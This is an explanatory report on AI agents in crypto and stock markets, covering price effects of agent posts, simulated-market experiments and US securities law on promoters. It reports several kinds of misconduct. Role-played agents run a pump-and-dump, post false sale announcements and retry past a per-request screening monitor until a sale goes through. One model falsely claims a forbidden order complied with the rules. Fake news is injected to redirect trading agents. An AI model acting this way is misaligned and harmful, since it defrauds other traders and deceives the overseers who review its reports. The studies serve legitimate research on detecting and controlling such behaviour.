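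The Lobstar Wilde transfer, in which an agent mistakenly gave away all its donated tokens, shows how hard it can be to say who lost. The donors had already given up the tokens. Whoever owned the wallet lost the holding, but had not paid for it and could never have sold it for the displayed price. Other holders of the token had made no mistake, but the recipient's sale lowered the price of what they owned.

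When one agent pays another, the seller may take the money and deliver nothing. The owner of the buyer's wallet would then bear the loss and have to find out who ran the other agent. *SoK* cites an estimate that agents on Virtuals had paid one another more than $3 million without escrow, an arrangement in which a third party holds the money until the seller delivers. The estimate comes from people proposing a new payment standard, and nobody has audited it.

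### Prices after an agent posts

aixbt, an X account that comments on crypto tokens and has its own token, is probably the agent whose posts traders have followed most closely. It gained over 300,000 followers in less than three months. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a controlled study of prices around posts by aixbt or any other AI agent. There are only tallies by traders and the crypto press.

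BeInCrypto's *AI Agent AiXBT Shilled 416 Tokens With a 48% Win Rate* gives the largest of these records, from January 2025. Of the 416 tokens aixbt had promoted, 48% rose afterward, and the average return was 19%. The article doesn't give the time period for these returns or include a comparison group. Since fewer than half of the tokens rose, the median pick gained nothing, and large gains on a minority of the tokens must have produced the average.

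In Mongardini and Mei's price data, 6,927 memecoins rose and 6,938 fell between mid-October 2024 and mid-January 2025, excluding those that nobody traded. A person picking at random might therefore have matched aixbt's 48%. The comparison is crude because the time windows may differ and aixbt didn't cover only memecoins. One trader's experiment, reported by CryptoRank, looks better for the agent. In it, 117 of aixbt's picks returned 24% on average during a weak week for the market, but the experiment covered only that week.

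Khemani (2025), in *Analyzing the performance, technical features and potential value accumulation path*, looked at a week of aixbt's posts. He found that prices jumped, especially for AI tokens worth less than $100 million, and that most returned to normal trading within hours. Followers rushing to buy in shallow pools would be likely to cause such brief jumps in small tokens. But he doesn't say how many posts he counted or how similar tokens did in the same hours, and AI-agent tokens as a group were near their all-time peak that month.

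His two main examples are hard to interpret. PIPPIN rose more than 600% after aixbt posted about it on 9 January, but its founder had recently announced a new software framework, which might have attracted buyers anyway. The other token, MIRA, went from nothing to a market capitalization of $70 million within hours, and aixbt posted about it during the rise, so the rise probably caused the post. An agent that reads social media to find popular tokens will often mention ones that are already going up, so a simple comparison of prices before and after its posts will overstate its influence.

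People who expect a promotion can also buy before it appears. Ardia and Bluteau (2023), in *The Role of Twitter in Cryptocurrency Pump-and-Dumps*, found that Twitter promotion had notable effects on returns before the pump-and-dump event. A fair test would therefore have to begin measuring well before the post.

Human promoters seem to have similar effects. Researchers at Indiana University's Kelley School of Business estimated that someone who bought a small token on the day an influencer tweeted about it, and held it for 30 days, would lose 7.9%. Only buyers who sold soon after the tweet could profit. *Machine Tweeting* (Chen, 2026) found that when bots spread companies' earnings tweets, share prices rose briefly and then fell back. So aixbt's posts could plausibly have caused short-lived rises, though the tallies can't show that they did.

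It is also unclear who writes aixbt's posts. Khemani was 99% sure that software alone wrote its replies, because there were more than 2,000 a day and anyone could watch the log as the program composed them. The hourly posts, which recommend tokens to everybody, had no such log, and he couldn't rule out a human author. He adds that the developers choose what information the model receives. A project could pay them to include more about its token, and the model would then recommend that token without any sign of the payment.

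### How much manipulation happens anyway

When a token rises after an agent's post, someone else may also be pushing up the price. Mongardini and Mei report that 82.6% of high-performing memecoins showed signs of manipulation. That figure covers only the 707 tokens that more than doubled in three months, about 3.5% of those they tracked, and they counted concentrated ownership as a sign. In 359 of the 707, the ten largest holders had more than 30% of the supply. Concentrated ownership makes a price easier to manipulate, but it isn't manipulation, and many legitimate new tokens probably start out that way.

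The trading evidence is stronger. The paper reports signs of wash trading, in which people trade with themselves to make a token look busy, in 282 tokens. These tokens had days when volume jumped by more than 500% while the price moved less than 5%, along with signs such as traders who had bought and sold almost equal amounts. Forty tokens had the small, price-raising purchases described earlier, including 11 that also showed signs of wash trading. In total, 311 tokens, or 44%, had suspicious trading. The headline figure includes another 273, almost entirely because of who held them.

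Of the 60 tokens with a pump and dump, 37 (62%) had earlier wash trading or small purchases of this kind. That is higher than 44%, as one would expect if manipulators use such trades to prepare the market before selling, but the gap is not enormous.

The rate for ordinary memecoins may be far lower. *Decompose Market Manipulation Strategies*, by Ding, Luo and Xu, sampled 6,000 coins from pump.fun, weighted them to represent the whole site, and found wash-trading bots in about 4% of projects. The two studies define wash trading differently, but much of the gap must come from the first study having looked only at successful coins. The higher rate is more relevant to an agent that endorses coins after they have soared.

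Ding and colleagues also come closest to showing that posts can cause trading. They identified the minute a bot began leaving fake comments about a coin, and compared the change in the number of traders with the change on comparable coins over the same period. Comment bots raised the number of traders by about 116%, and wash-trading bots by about 98%. Traders' average profits didn't improve. Creators earned about $432 more per project where someone used a wash-trading bot, and they started roughly half of the sell-offs.

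These bots are simple scripts that people rent, and they don't have a following like aixbt's. The same method would work for an AI agent's posts, given the exact time of each post and a set of similar tokens that the agent could have mentioned but didn't. It could still overstate the effect, because the operator chooses the timing. If someone switches on a comment bot when trading is already picking up, the bot causes only part of the jump that follows.

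## What experiments in simulated markets show

Public records show what an agent traded but rarely why. In a simulated market, researchers can log every order and message, and they can rerun the same day with the agent's posts switched off. They also control the agent's instructions, so they can test whether an agent told only to make money will start manipulating prices.

A person may explicitly ask an agent to manipulate a market, or give it a role that implies manipulation, such as promoting a token before its creator sells. A program may also learn to manipulate by trial and error because doing so is profitable. The difference matters legally because it bears on intent.

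### A trading program that could also post

In *The Accidental Pump and Dump*, Byrd (2025) gave a trading program control of a language model that wrote social media posts. An earlier version, *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025), describes the experiment in detail and is the source of the figures here. Byrd kept the social feed simulated and offline to avoid accidentally committing securities fraud.

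The trading program used reinforcement learning. It tried actions, received a numerical reward after each one, and shifted toward the actions that had brought higher rewards. It traded eight stocks and one fund on a simulated exchange that replayed five days of Nasdaq's complete order flow for those securities.

About every 30 seconds, the program produced two numbers. The first set how many shares to buy or sell, with holdings limited to 1,000 shares long or short. The second, between −1 and 1, set the mood of a post. Byrd's software turned this number into words such as "extremely negative" and asked Llama 3.2, a small language model from Meta, to write a post in that mood about the latest orders. The reward was the percentage change in the value of the program's portfolio since its last action, so a post could increase the reward only by affecting the price.

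About once a minute, a simpler trader took a random sample of recent posts from the feed, used another model to label each one positive, neutral or negative, and traded in the direction of the overall sentiment. Because it did not learn, it could not stop relying on the feed.

Byrd trained the program on five passes through one hour of a single day, then tested it on the same hour. In the comparison condition, both traders were active in the same market but the program could not post. Byrd ran 180 trials of each condition.

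The program's daily profit averaged $533 across the nine symbols without posting and $803 with it, a 51% increase that agrees with the 50% Byrd reports. The average rose for seven of the nine symbols and the median for eight. But profits varied widely from trial to trial. If the trials were independent, the $270 difference would be only about 1.4 times its standard error, which chance could easily produce. Both conditions used the same days, so a matched comparison might be more precise, but Byrd doesn't report one.

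It is also unclear who paid for the gain. The sentiment-following trader lost about $17 a day without the posts and $20 with them, far too little to account for the $270. Most of the rest presumably came from trading against the replayed orders, whose senders could not react. The program had also already practiced on the test hour. In a separate test without posting, it averaged over $500 on its practice hour and only $20 on a later half hour.

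Byrd concludes that the program learned to steer the other trader by choosing the mood of its posts. The profits support this, but they don't show that the program carried out a full pump and dump, because Byrd doesn't report how often it praised a stock and then sold it.

Nobody told the program to mislead anyone. It had no information about what its second number did, and the language model had no information about what the program owned. Someone searching the logs would find that a person had connected the program to an audience of traders and rewarded it only for profit, but they probably wouldn't find a plan to deceive.

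### Bubbles without any messages

Trading programs can learn to distort prices without posting. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes experiments in which several programs traded on information about an asset's value. The programs used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of the estimated payoff from each action in each situation. Traders like these erode one another's profits when they compete hard, but in many of the simulations the programs settled on trading less aggressively and earned more.

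*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) describes simulated markets in which trading programs sustained collusive profits "without agreement, communication, or intent". In markets with little random trading, the programs sustained these profits through a threat. If one program traded too much, the price crossed a threshold and the others responded by trading aggressively. In markets with a great deal of random trading, the programs had abandoned aggressive trading after a few bad results, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity".

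The same researchers then let the programs plan ahead. When the asset's value rose, the programs bought enough to push the price above that value, which attracted traders who buy whatever is going up. The programs then sold to them as the price fell back, completing a pump and dump without any promotional message.

The scheme is difficult to coordinate. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, explains that once a bubble is large, each participant does better by abandoning the plan, and that if no large bubble forms, the others have little way to punish a participant who abandoned it. The programs overcame both problems by using more elaborate price thresholds, and they converged on destabilizing strategies when trend-following was strong.

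Goldstein argues that such results should carry over to real markets better than results from experiments on people, because AI agents don't distinguish a laboratory from a real market. That may be true of the agents, but the researchers also invented the trend-followers in the simulation, and real trend-followers may leave the market after losing money. Memecoin markets are probably among the most similar to the simulation, since many memecoin buyers chase rising prices.

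### Agents with manipulative roles

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Says Yes*, put ten agents on a virtual crypto exchange, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. Each agent had a role and could trade, send public and private messages, and launch tokens. The "whale", which had $500,000, was told to launch a token, recruit the promoter, attract small buyers and plan an exit. The promoter was told to buy in, build public enthusiasm and exit before the whale. Three retail traders, with $10,000 each, were inclined to trust confident messages.

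The experiment by Li and colleagues had eight runs of 72 cycles each, and each agent took one turn per cycle. The models chose the wording, the timing and the individual trades. The experiment can't show whether a language model would think of a pump and dump by itself, and Li and colleagues don't claim that it does.

In the run the researchers reconstruct most fully, the whale created a token called MOON and kept 35 million MOON. It privately told the promoter that it held over 70% of the supply and asked for a message about "community momentum". The promoter bought some MOON, publicly predicted a gain of three to five times with "limited downside", and privately planned to sell three cycles later. A retail trader then spent about $4,000 on MOON, citing the promoter's analysis.

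In half of the runs, including this one, another language model screened each financial request before it reached the exchange. It could allow the request, block it, or flag it, which only left a note. In cycle 3 it blocked sales by both the whale and the promoter. But it didn't screen messages, and both agents had written messages announcing the sales as if they had gone through. The retail trader acted on these false messages and sold half its MOON, explaining that the promoters had sold.

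That follower seems to have recovered slightly more than the original $4,000. The whale still held all its tokens. It tried to sell four more times in cycles 49 to 52, and the screening model blocked every attempt. In cycle 53 the model flagged the whale's next request but didn't block it. By the end of that cycle the 35 million MOON were gone from the whale's account and its cash had risen by about $17,000.

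The screening failed to detect the pattern because it checked each request separately. The screening model had access to the agent's recent memory and up to five of its earlier messages, but not to its assigned role, its inbox or anything other agents had written. Each block also applied to only one request, so the whale could try again. Launching, praising, buying and selling a token are all ordinary actions, and the scheme is visible only to someone who connects them across several accounts.

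In the four screened runs, the model labeled 2,878 of 5,435 requests as suspicious and blocked 503 of those (17.5%). It blocked 46% of the requests it labeled as pump-and-dump, 11% of those it labeled as coordinated manipulation, and 4% of those it labeled as wash trading. These figures show how strict the screening was but not how accurate it was, because the same model assigned the labels and made the blocking decisions.

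The screening may still have limited the damage. When the simulated market was rising, the whale finished 5% and 9% ahead in the two screened runs, compared with 28% and 65% in the two unscreened ones. Li and colleagues don't attribute the difference to the screening, which is reasonable with only two runs of each kind.

### Ordinary tasks and outright requests

Language models behaved differently when they had a legitimate job. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,680 short trading sessions with two newer Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The models had to either buy a fixed quantity cheaply or act as a market maker, which continuously offers to both buy and sell. Surveillance rules checked for spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them, to give a false impression of supply or demand.

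No session triggered a spoofing alert. Every alert was for a "self-match", in which a model's new order traded against one of its own earlier orders. Self-matches can create misleading volume, as wash trades do, but here they look like carelessness. As a market maker with no controls, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions. With a one-sentence reminder about conduct, it did so in 2 of 30.

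Nandi and colleagues also asked Sonnet directly to design a spoofing schedule that would escape detection. Sonnet refused in all 240 rounds and offered to help detect spoofing instead, but they tried only one wording of the request.

| Study | What people asked of the agent | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Byrd | Increase a portfolio's value | Earned more when it could also post |
| Goldstein | Earn trading profits | Inflated prices and then sold |
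| Li and colleagues | Play a whale or promoter with a plan to exit | Carried out the plan |
| Nandi and colleagues | Buy shares or make a market | Sometimes traded with itself |
| Nandi and colleagues | Design a spoofing schedule | Refused |

An operator clearly doesn't need to write "manipulate the price" to get manipulation. The experiments don't establish that models refuse a crude request but accept the same thing as a role, because Li and colleagues used an older, smaller model and the tasks differed. The character file that sets up an ElizaOS agent also assigns a role, and a file describing a tireless promoter of one token could have a similar effect. Somebody wrote that file and others can read it, but Byrd's trading program had no written instructions. It couldn't have refused anything, because it only adjusted numbers in response to rewards.

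Milder pressure also makes language models submit more prohibited orders. In *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), current models traded under written rules with either a cautious or an aggressive persona, and software rejected any order that was not allowed. The software rejected 3% of orders from a cautious GPT-6 Astra and 15% from an aggressive one. The rates were 9% and 14% for Claude Fable, and 9% and 29% for Kimi K3. All three models also had more orders rejected when told to maximize profit than when told to seek good returns within the rules.

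Some of these rejections were honest mistakes, because the original instructions omitted information that the rules depended on. Prices in Luo and colleagues' simulation were fixed in advance, so no order could have moved them, and the results concern rule-breaking under pressure rather than manipulation itself.

One trade from an earlier model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, shows why an agent's explanation is poor evidence of its reasons. The model wrote that a stock had risen 15.4%, well past the 10% limit for trading, but still submitted a sale and stated that the order complied with every rule. Such statements can also mislead a reviewer. Claude Fable, acting as an auditor, accepted more forbidden orders when it could read the trader's rationale, though explicitly telling it to check the rules reduced the error. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) accordingly ranks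 an agent's account of itself below records that the agent doesn't control.

### What controls on spoofing cost

The language models never spoofed, so Nandi and colleagues tested their controls against scripts and automated searches that did. Spoofing needs an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell, so it does not happen in the simple memecoin pools described earlier. It could happen when people connect agents to accounts at exchanges such as Coinbase.

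A check on the size of each order did little, because a script could split a large order into small ones. A cap on the total quantity that a trader could display worked better. With the cap at twice the usual depth (the quantity that other traders offer at the best prices), the most effective spoofing schedules gained roughly 37% to 44% less from the price movements they caused. With the cap at the usual depth, they gained 59% to 67% less. These figures are rough because they compare the best results from different searches. Under the assumption that only orders near the best price affect other traders, the looser cap reduced the gain by 0% to 24%.

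The "gain" here is also not a profit. The spoofing strategies lost money overall, and moving the price only made their losses smaller.

The stricter cap hurt honest traders. It shut out large market makers almost entirely, and a program buying on a schedule completed 20 percentage points less of its order. The looser cap didn't affect small market makers or scheduled buyers, but a patient market maker lost 31% of its volume, with no detectable change in profit. The full set of controls reduced Sonnet's completed two-sided trading by about 15%, mostly by limiting the number of prices at which it could place orders.

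Surveillance after the fact also had drawbacks. The automated searches found schedules that triggered none of the written spoofing rules. A detector trained on examples of such schedules caught all 2,400 test sessions, but it also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by an honest large market maker. It would probably miss some sessions by a spoofer who used a different style.

Nandi and colleagues warn that when an operator reports no alerts, this may reflect the controls on the agent rather than its behavior. Their cap stopped a trader from displaying more than twice the usual depth, but one of their alarms required three times the usual depth. With the cap on, that alarm could never sound, whatever the trader intended.

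### One false post and many honest agents

An agent can also move prices because someone has deceived it. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of explosions at the White House, and US stocks lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested whether AI trading agents can be deceived in the same way. Their attacker could only post in public and had no access to the agent's instructions or account.

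Researchers built a simple trading agent on GPT-4o-mini, an older, inexpensive OpenAI model, and recorded its decisions on 15 US stocks with and without a false item in its news. False information changed the decision 62% of the time on average. Text that tried to override the agent's instructions, the attack security researchers usually study, worked 14% of the time. The agent's job is to act on news, so it can act on false news without breaking any rule. Two short false reports about executives changed its decision on every stock in every trial, and surrounding one such report with 240 ordinary headlines didn't protect the agent.

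Stronger models were only partly protected. GPT-5 changed its decision in 45% of tests with five of the most effective items. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored false items that carried a warning label but acted on 46% of them when they appeared as ordinary headlines.

The false news led each agent to place about $16,000 of orders, out of $20,000 available. If a thousand agents read the same feed and reacted alike, they would place about $16 million of orders in the same direction. But Wang and Saxena measured decisions against historical prices, so this experiment can't show how far those orders would move a price.

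A companion study, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), added a simulated market. Wang and Saxena first recorded how three newer models traded a single position, and all three sold everything after one fake headline. They then filled the market with agents that decided the same way. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the price in every run, because each agent sold its whole position in a single order and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle.

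The agents could also worsen a crash when there was no attacker. In a simulated crash the size of the one in May 2010, when US share prices briefly collapsed, the price fell 9.2%. Adding 400 agents whose model sells when prices fall deepened the drop to 17.3%.

The trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks did not start in any of the 300 runs with the fake headline. Two other controls removed both effects: an automatic halt that doesn't wait for a language model to respond, and firm loss limits outside the model. Wang and Saxena found no automatic halt of this kind in the papers on 15 academic trading systems. They also found no enforced stop-loss or position limit outside the model in the seven systems with public code.

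The size of the crash depends on how much the agents own compared with the rest of the market, and real agents differ from one another more than these copies did. Still, none of the 400 agents' operators would have manipulated the market. Each could truthfully say that their agent sold because it read bad news. Whoever wrote the headline intended to deceive, but the operators had all chosen agents that sell everything after reading one unverified report.

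### Whether language models herd

These crashes seem to conflict with experiments by the Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee. They repeated a well-known herding study, first run on financial professionals, with language models as the traders. Each trader has some private information and can see what earlier traders did. A trader herds when it ignores its private information and follows the crowd.

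*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that AI models herded less than human professionals in simulated markets. The models followed their private information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Information cascades, in which traders copy those before them regardless of their own information, made up 0% to 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'.

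Other experiments also find that models are less prone than people to bubbles and crashes, but that they behave like one another. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) used a type of market in which human participants tend to produce bubbles and crashes. The models mostly kept prices close to the asset's underlying value, but their final portfolios were more alike than people's, which suggests they used similar strategies. Wang and Saxena cite a study of a prediction market in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones, and another in which traders that read the same misleading commentary mispriced an asset together.

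These results are compatible because agents can trade alike either by copying each other or by responding to the same information. Hansen and Lee gave each trader its own information, and a model that relies on its own information won't copy its neighbors. If every agent reads the same headline, however, relying on that information makes them all trade the same way. Independence therefore protects a market from herding but not from a shared false report, and it may even make the reaction to the report stronger, since no agent waits to see how the others respond.

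The mix of models also matters. *Machine Spirits* (2026) placed six agents in a simple asset market for 50 periods and found that different language models behaved very differently. The calm prices in earlier experiments may therefore reflect which models the researchers used. A market in which most operators choose the same model could behave quite differently from one with many models, even if no individual agent is more reckless.

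Nobody has yet tested whether agents' trades become more alike when a market is under stress, according to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk*. Wang and Saxena's simulated crash comes close, but all its agents followed the recorded behavior of a single model, so they were alike from the start.

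## Promoters and paid endorsements under securities law

US securities law has separate rules for people who help found the business behind a security and for people who are paid to endorse the security. Neither set of rules applies unless the asset is a security, and the SEC now considers most memecoins not to be securities. An operator in Ayrey's position, who approved an agent's endorsement of a stranger's token and received some of the tokens as a gift, may therefore not have had to disclose anything to buyers under these rules.

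### Whether a memecoin is a security

The statutory list of securities includes stocks, bonds and "investment contracts", which Congress left undefined. The Supreme Court defined them in 1946 in *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* Howey sold plots in a citrus grove along with contracts to manage the land and share the profits. The buyers did not want to farm, and the Court held that they had bought investment contracts as well as land.

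Lawyers often break the Howey test into four parts. An arrangement is an investment contract only if a buyer (1) invests money or something else of value (2) in a common enterprise (3) with a reasonable expectation of profit (4) from the efforts of others. The SEC counts three parts because it combines the last two. The efforts must be managerial and affect whether the enterprise succeeds, so clerical work doesn't count.

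Memecoin buyers spend money and usually hope for a profit, so the dispute is over whether they invest in a common enterprise and whether they expect the profit to come from other people's efforts. In the February 2025 statement on memecoins, SEC staff reasoned that nobody pools the buyers' money to develop anything, and that any profit comes from speculation and market sentiment. They added that hyping a coin on social media and getting it listed on trading platforms would probably not be enough to change that analysis. By that reasoning, an AI agent's endorsement could account for most of a coin's price without making the coin a security, because an endorsement doesn't count as managerial effort.

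The staff excluded coins that don't fit their description and products labeled memecoins to evade the law. They also warned that other federal and state laws still apply to fraud. The statement had no legal force and gave the views of one division of the agency. The staff acknowledged that a coin's status depends on the facts of its sale.

*Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026), which the SEC issued with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission in March 2026, supersedes the SEC staff's view. It classes memecoins as "digital collectibles", which are not securities in themselves. Someone can still sell a collectible as part of an investment contract, as people have done with whisky, beavers and chinchillas. This happens when the issuer attracts buyers by promising managerial work from which buyers could reasonably expect to profit. The promise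 must reach buyers before or at the time of the sale, and a vague promise probably isn't enough. Promises by fans or other holders don't count unless the issuer authorized them or colluded in them.

On this reading, GOAT was almost certainly not a security. Its anonymous creator isn't known to have promised to do any work on it, and an endorsement calling it a funny meme contained no such promise.

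The argument is stronger for a token sold alongside an agent that is supposed to invest, such as those of ai16z or Axelrod. Buyers may expect profits from the agent's trading and from the work of the team that maintains it, and a detailed roadmap from that team is the kind of promise the SEC describes. Whether a program's trading counts as the "efforts of others" is unsettled, but this may not matter much, since people have to build and maintain the program.

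### How long the SEC's view will last

An act of Congress would be harder to reverse than an agency's interpretation. The proposed CLARITY Act would divide oversight of crypto between the SEC and the CFTC and give the CFTC the larger share, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). The House passed a version in 2025. EconoTimes' *Lummis Frames CLARITY Act Dispute Around Crypto Contract Terms* (2026) reports that a Senate motion to move toward debating the bill failed 49–50 on 15 September 2026, so senators never voted on the bill itself. In mid-November, Daodu (2026) was still asking in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* whether it could pass before January. If it doesn't, the bill expires and its supporters must reintroduce it in the new Congress.

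A later Commission could therefore withdraw the 2026 interpretation. The SEC generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so until October 2029 it could seek one for a post published in October 2024. Whoever published the post couldn't claim to have relied on the staff statement or the interpretation, because neither existed at the time. Still, a court might be reluctant to penalize someone for conduct that the agency had since said securities law doesn't cover.

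Private buyers can sue without waiting for the SEC to change its position. The SEC and CFTC acknowledge that the Howey test remains binding, and since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. *Entertainment or Investment*, the law firm Fenwick's analysis of the 2025 statement, therefore warns memecoin projects that legal risk remains and that courts will look at the economic realities of each sale.

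The obvious claim is under section 12 of the Securities Act, which lets someone who bought an unregistered security recover the price from the seller. A person can count as a seller without having owned the tokens sold. In a brief to the Supreme Court in *Pinter v. Dahl*, the Justice Department argued that "seller" should include anyone who urged the purchase and was motivated in significant part by their own financial interests or the owner's. The Court adopted a similar test in 1988. An operator who holds a token and has an agent tell followers to buy it could therefore be a seller, if the token is a security. But buyers must sue within one year of the violation, so anyone who bought GOAT in 2024 is too late.

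### Two meanings of "promoter"

In everyday speech, a promoter is anyone who publicizes something. SEC staff used the word that way in 2025 when they described a memecoin's promoter as trying to attract an enthusiastic online community. The 2026 interpretation has nearly the same sentence but uses the clearer word "creator."

Rule 405 under the Securities Act defines "promoter" more narrowly, and the SEC's *Guide to Definitions of Terms Used in Form D* (2017) reproduces the definition. A person is a promoter if they take the initiative, alone or with others, in founding and organizing an issuer's business. So is anyone who, in connection with that founding, receives at least 10% of any class of the issuer's securities, or of the proceeds from selling that class, in return for services or property. People who receive their share solely as underwriting commissions or solely in return for property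 are exempt if they take no other part in founding the business.

Suppose a team creates a billion tokens that qualify as securities. Someone who helps plan the launch in return for 100 million of them is a promoter under Rule 405. An influencer who receives the same number a month later for a series of posts probably isn't, because the posts had nothing to do with founding the business, even though most people would call the influencer the promoter.

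The main consequence of being a promoter under Rule 405 is disclosure, and the status isn't itself an offense. For example, a company that sells securities privately often has to name its promoters on Form D, the notice it files with the SEC. If a memecoin's creator files nothing, there is no form that would name the promoters.

An operator who only approves an endorsement of a stranger's token is not a promoter in this sense, because the token already existed and the stranger founded whatever enterprise there was. Later gifts from holders don't change that, and they are usually too small to meet the definition anyway. For example, Ayrey's GOAT came to roughly 0.1% of the supply and the agent's to 0.2%.

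SCOOP is a harder case because half its supply, well over the 10% threshold, went to Truth Terminal's wallet as the inventor's share. If SCOOP were a security, one could argue that the recipient received the tokens for services in founding it. But no one had agreed to provide services, and a model produced the idea before anyone planned the coin. If the idea counts as property instead, the exception probably applies. The operator would look much more like a promoter if he had talked to the creator before the launch.

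### The rule on paid endorsements

Section 17(b) of the Securities Act (*15 USC 77q*) covers promoters in the everyday sense. It prohibits anyone from publishing a description of a security in return for payment from an issuer, underwriter or dealer without fully disclosing the payment and its amount. Congress adopted it in 1933 to deal with "tipster sheets" and newspaper articles whose opinions seemed unbiased but were paid for.

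Any communication that describes a security meets the publication requirement, even if it doesn't offer the security for sale, so a one-line post on X would qualify. The prohibition applies to a "person", which an AI agent is not. An operator who selects a draft and publishes it is plainly the person publishing it. If the agent posts unattended, the operator could argue that they never saw the post, although they set up the account and left it running.

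Section 17(b) covers only descriptions of securities, so a claim over the promotion of an ordinary memecoin would fail under the SEC's current view that such coins are not securities. If the token is a security, the Act's exemptions for particular types of securities do not apply to section 17(b).

The payment must come, directly or indirectly, from an issuer, an underwriter or a dealer. An issuer is anyone who issues a security or proposes to. An underwriter, roughly, buys securities from the issuer to resell to the public, or helps the issuer sell them. A dealer is in the business of trading securities. An ordinary token holder is none of these, although a full-time trader might be a dealer.

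The SEC's *Division of Enforcement's Response to Respondent's Motion for a Ruling* (2017) shows how much this limit matters. The agency's lawyers accused Alexander Kon of touting a small company's stock on four websites for $25,000. Kon had disclosed the amount but attributed it to a "third party", who was the son of the chief executive who had hired him. The lawyers argued that Kon had to say the money came from the issuer. But they accepted that a payment from a genuine outsider needs no disclosure, partly because it was "not clear" that an outsider would have an interest in favorable opinions.

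That assumption may be fair for an established company's shares, but it is a poor one for memecoins. Anyone who holds a large part of the supply benefits when an agent praises the coin, and can sell within minutes. A holder who bought on the open market could pay for a post, and section 17(b) would probably not require the publisher to disclose the payment.

Promoters must disclose at least that they were paid and how much. In an earlier case, the court also faulted promoters for not disclosing whether they had received cash or stock. Courts and the SEC have disagreed about whether promoters must also name the payer. In 2013, a federal court held in *SEC v. Recycle Tech* that disclosing the payment and its amount was enough, but the lawyers in Kon's case argued that the court had misread the statute. They also described the charge as "not a fraud-based" one. So an operator who sincerely believes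 the agent's praise would still have to disclose a payment for publishing it.

The SEC applied the rule in its 2022 settlement with Kim Kardashian, who had posted on Instagram about EMAX, a token sold by the EthereumMax project, with a link to the project's website. The SEC found that EMAX was a security and that Kardashian had received $250,000 for the post. Her "#ad" label disclosed that she was paid but not how much. Without admitting or denying the findings, Kardashian gave up the fee with interest, paid a $1 million penalty and agreed not to promote crypto securities for three years.

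The GOAT endorsement lacks the facts that made the Kardashian case simple. Kardashian received a known sum for a particular post, and the SEC treated the token she promoted as a security. Because the case settled, no judge ruled on that classification, and the present Commission might not classify the token the same way.

### When a gift counts as payment

Suppose a token is a security, an agent praises it with its operator's approval, and holders then send tokens to both the agent and the operator. Section 17(b) covers payments "received or to be received", so paying after the post doesn't avoid the rule. But the payment has to be for the description, so a later gift doesn't count if nobody had offered anything and the operator expected nothing. Most of the donors would also be ordinary holders, whose payments the rule doesn't cover.

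By the second endorsement, the operator knows that praise attracts gifts and may approve the post partly to attract more. That expectation isn't a deal, but a regular practice can be evidence of one. The SEC doesn't need an openly labeled fee to allege an exchange. In a case that began in 1982, it sued the publisher of a stock market magazine that ran flattering articles about companies. According to a Justice Department brief, the alleged payments included free articles, reprint orders and advertising bought in exchange for coverage. Reprints and advertising brought in between one-third and two-thirds of the magazine's revenue.

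A gift of tokens made in the hope of promotion falls between a thank-you and a fee. Sending tokens to a public address doesn't secure anyone's agreement to promote them, and the operator may not even notice the gift if the wallet holds hundreds of different coins. The argument that the tokens are payment becomes much stronger if the operator invites them from people who want coverage, or if the agent tends to post about a coin soon after receiving a large quantity of it. An operator who programmed the agent to favor whatever was in its wallet would in effect be offering promotion in exchange for tokens, even without speaking to any donor.

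The SEC and CFTC draw a similar line in their discussion of airdrops, in which an issuer sends free tokens to many wallets. Recipients who did nothing in return have not invested anything, while those who had to repost the issuer's message or write an article have provided a service in exchange for the tokens. The agencies were deciding whether the recipient had made an investment, not whether a later post was a paid endorsement. Still, tokens given in exchange for a repost would seem to be payment for it.

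Gifts from the token's creator are the most likely to count as payment from an issuer, because the creator is the obvious candidate for issuer. A creator who kept part of the supply gains from a favorable post, but that interest alone doesn't make the gift a payment. Someone would still have to show that the operator published the post in return for the gift, using messages, timing or what happened with other coins as evidence.

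When a token's creator is anonymous, the operator may see only that an unfamiliar address has sent some tokens, and may be unable to tell whether the sender is the creator or a fan. The rule covers tokens received "indirectly", so the creator can't avoid it by sending them through a friend, but this doesn't help an honest operator find out who the friend is. The safest course would be to state, in every post about a token, how many the operator and the agent hold and how they got them.

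Which wallet receives the gift can also matter. If the operator has the private key to the agent's wallet and can spend from it, tokens sent to the agent are hard to distinguish from tokens sent to the operator. If a foundation owns the wallet and the operator can't benefit from it, the operator could argue that they received nothing.

### A donor who gave before the token existed

Section 17(b) restricts the person who publishes the description, so a donor who posts nothing doesn't violate it directly. Rule 405 could in principle cover an early donor, since people usually found a business before it issues any securities. A donor who paid for an agent to launch its own token and helped plan the launch would have taken the initiative in founding the enterprise, even if the launch took place months later.

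Andreessen's grant falls well short of this. There is no evidence that it paid for any part of GOAT's launch, or that Andreessen received 10% of anything. The publicity may have helped GOAT later, but that would not make him a founder of its issuer.

The answer might have been different if the agent's planned $TRUTH token had gone ahead. A donor who had agreed to fund it in return for a tenth of the supply would need to show that they received the tokens solely in exchange for property and took no other part in the launch. A donor who also offered advice or introductions could lose that exception.

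### Disclosure if the token isn't a security

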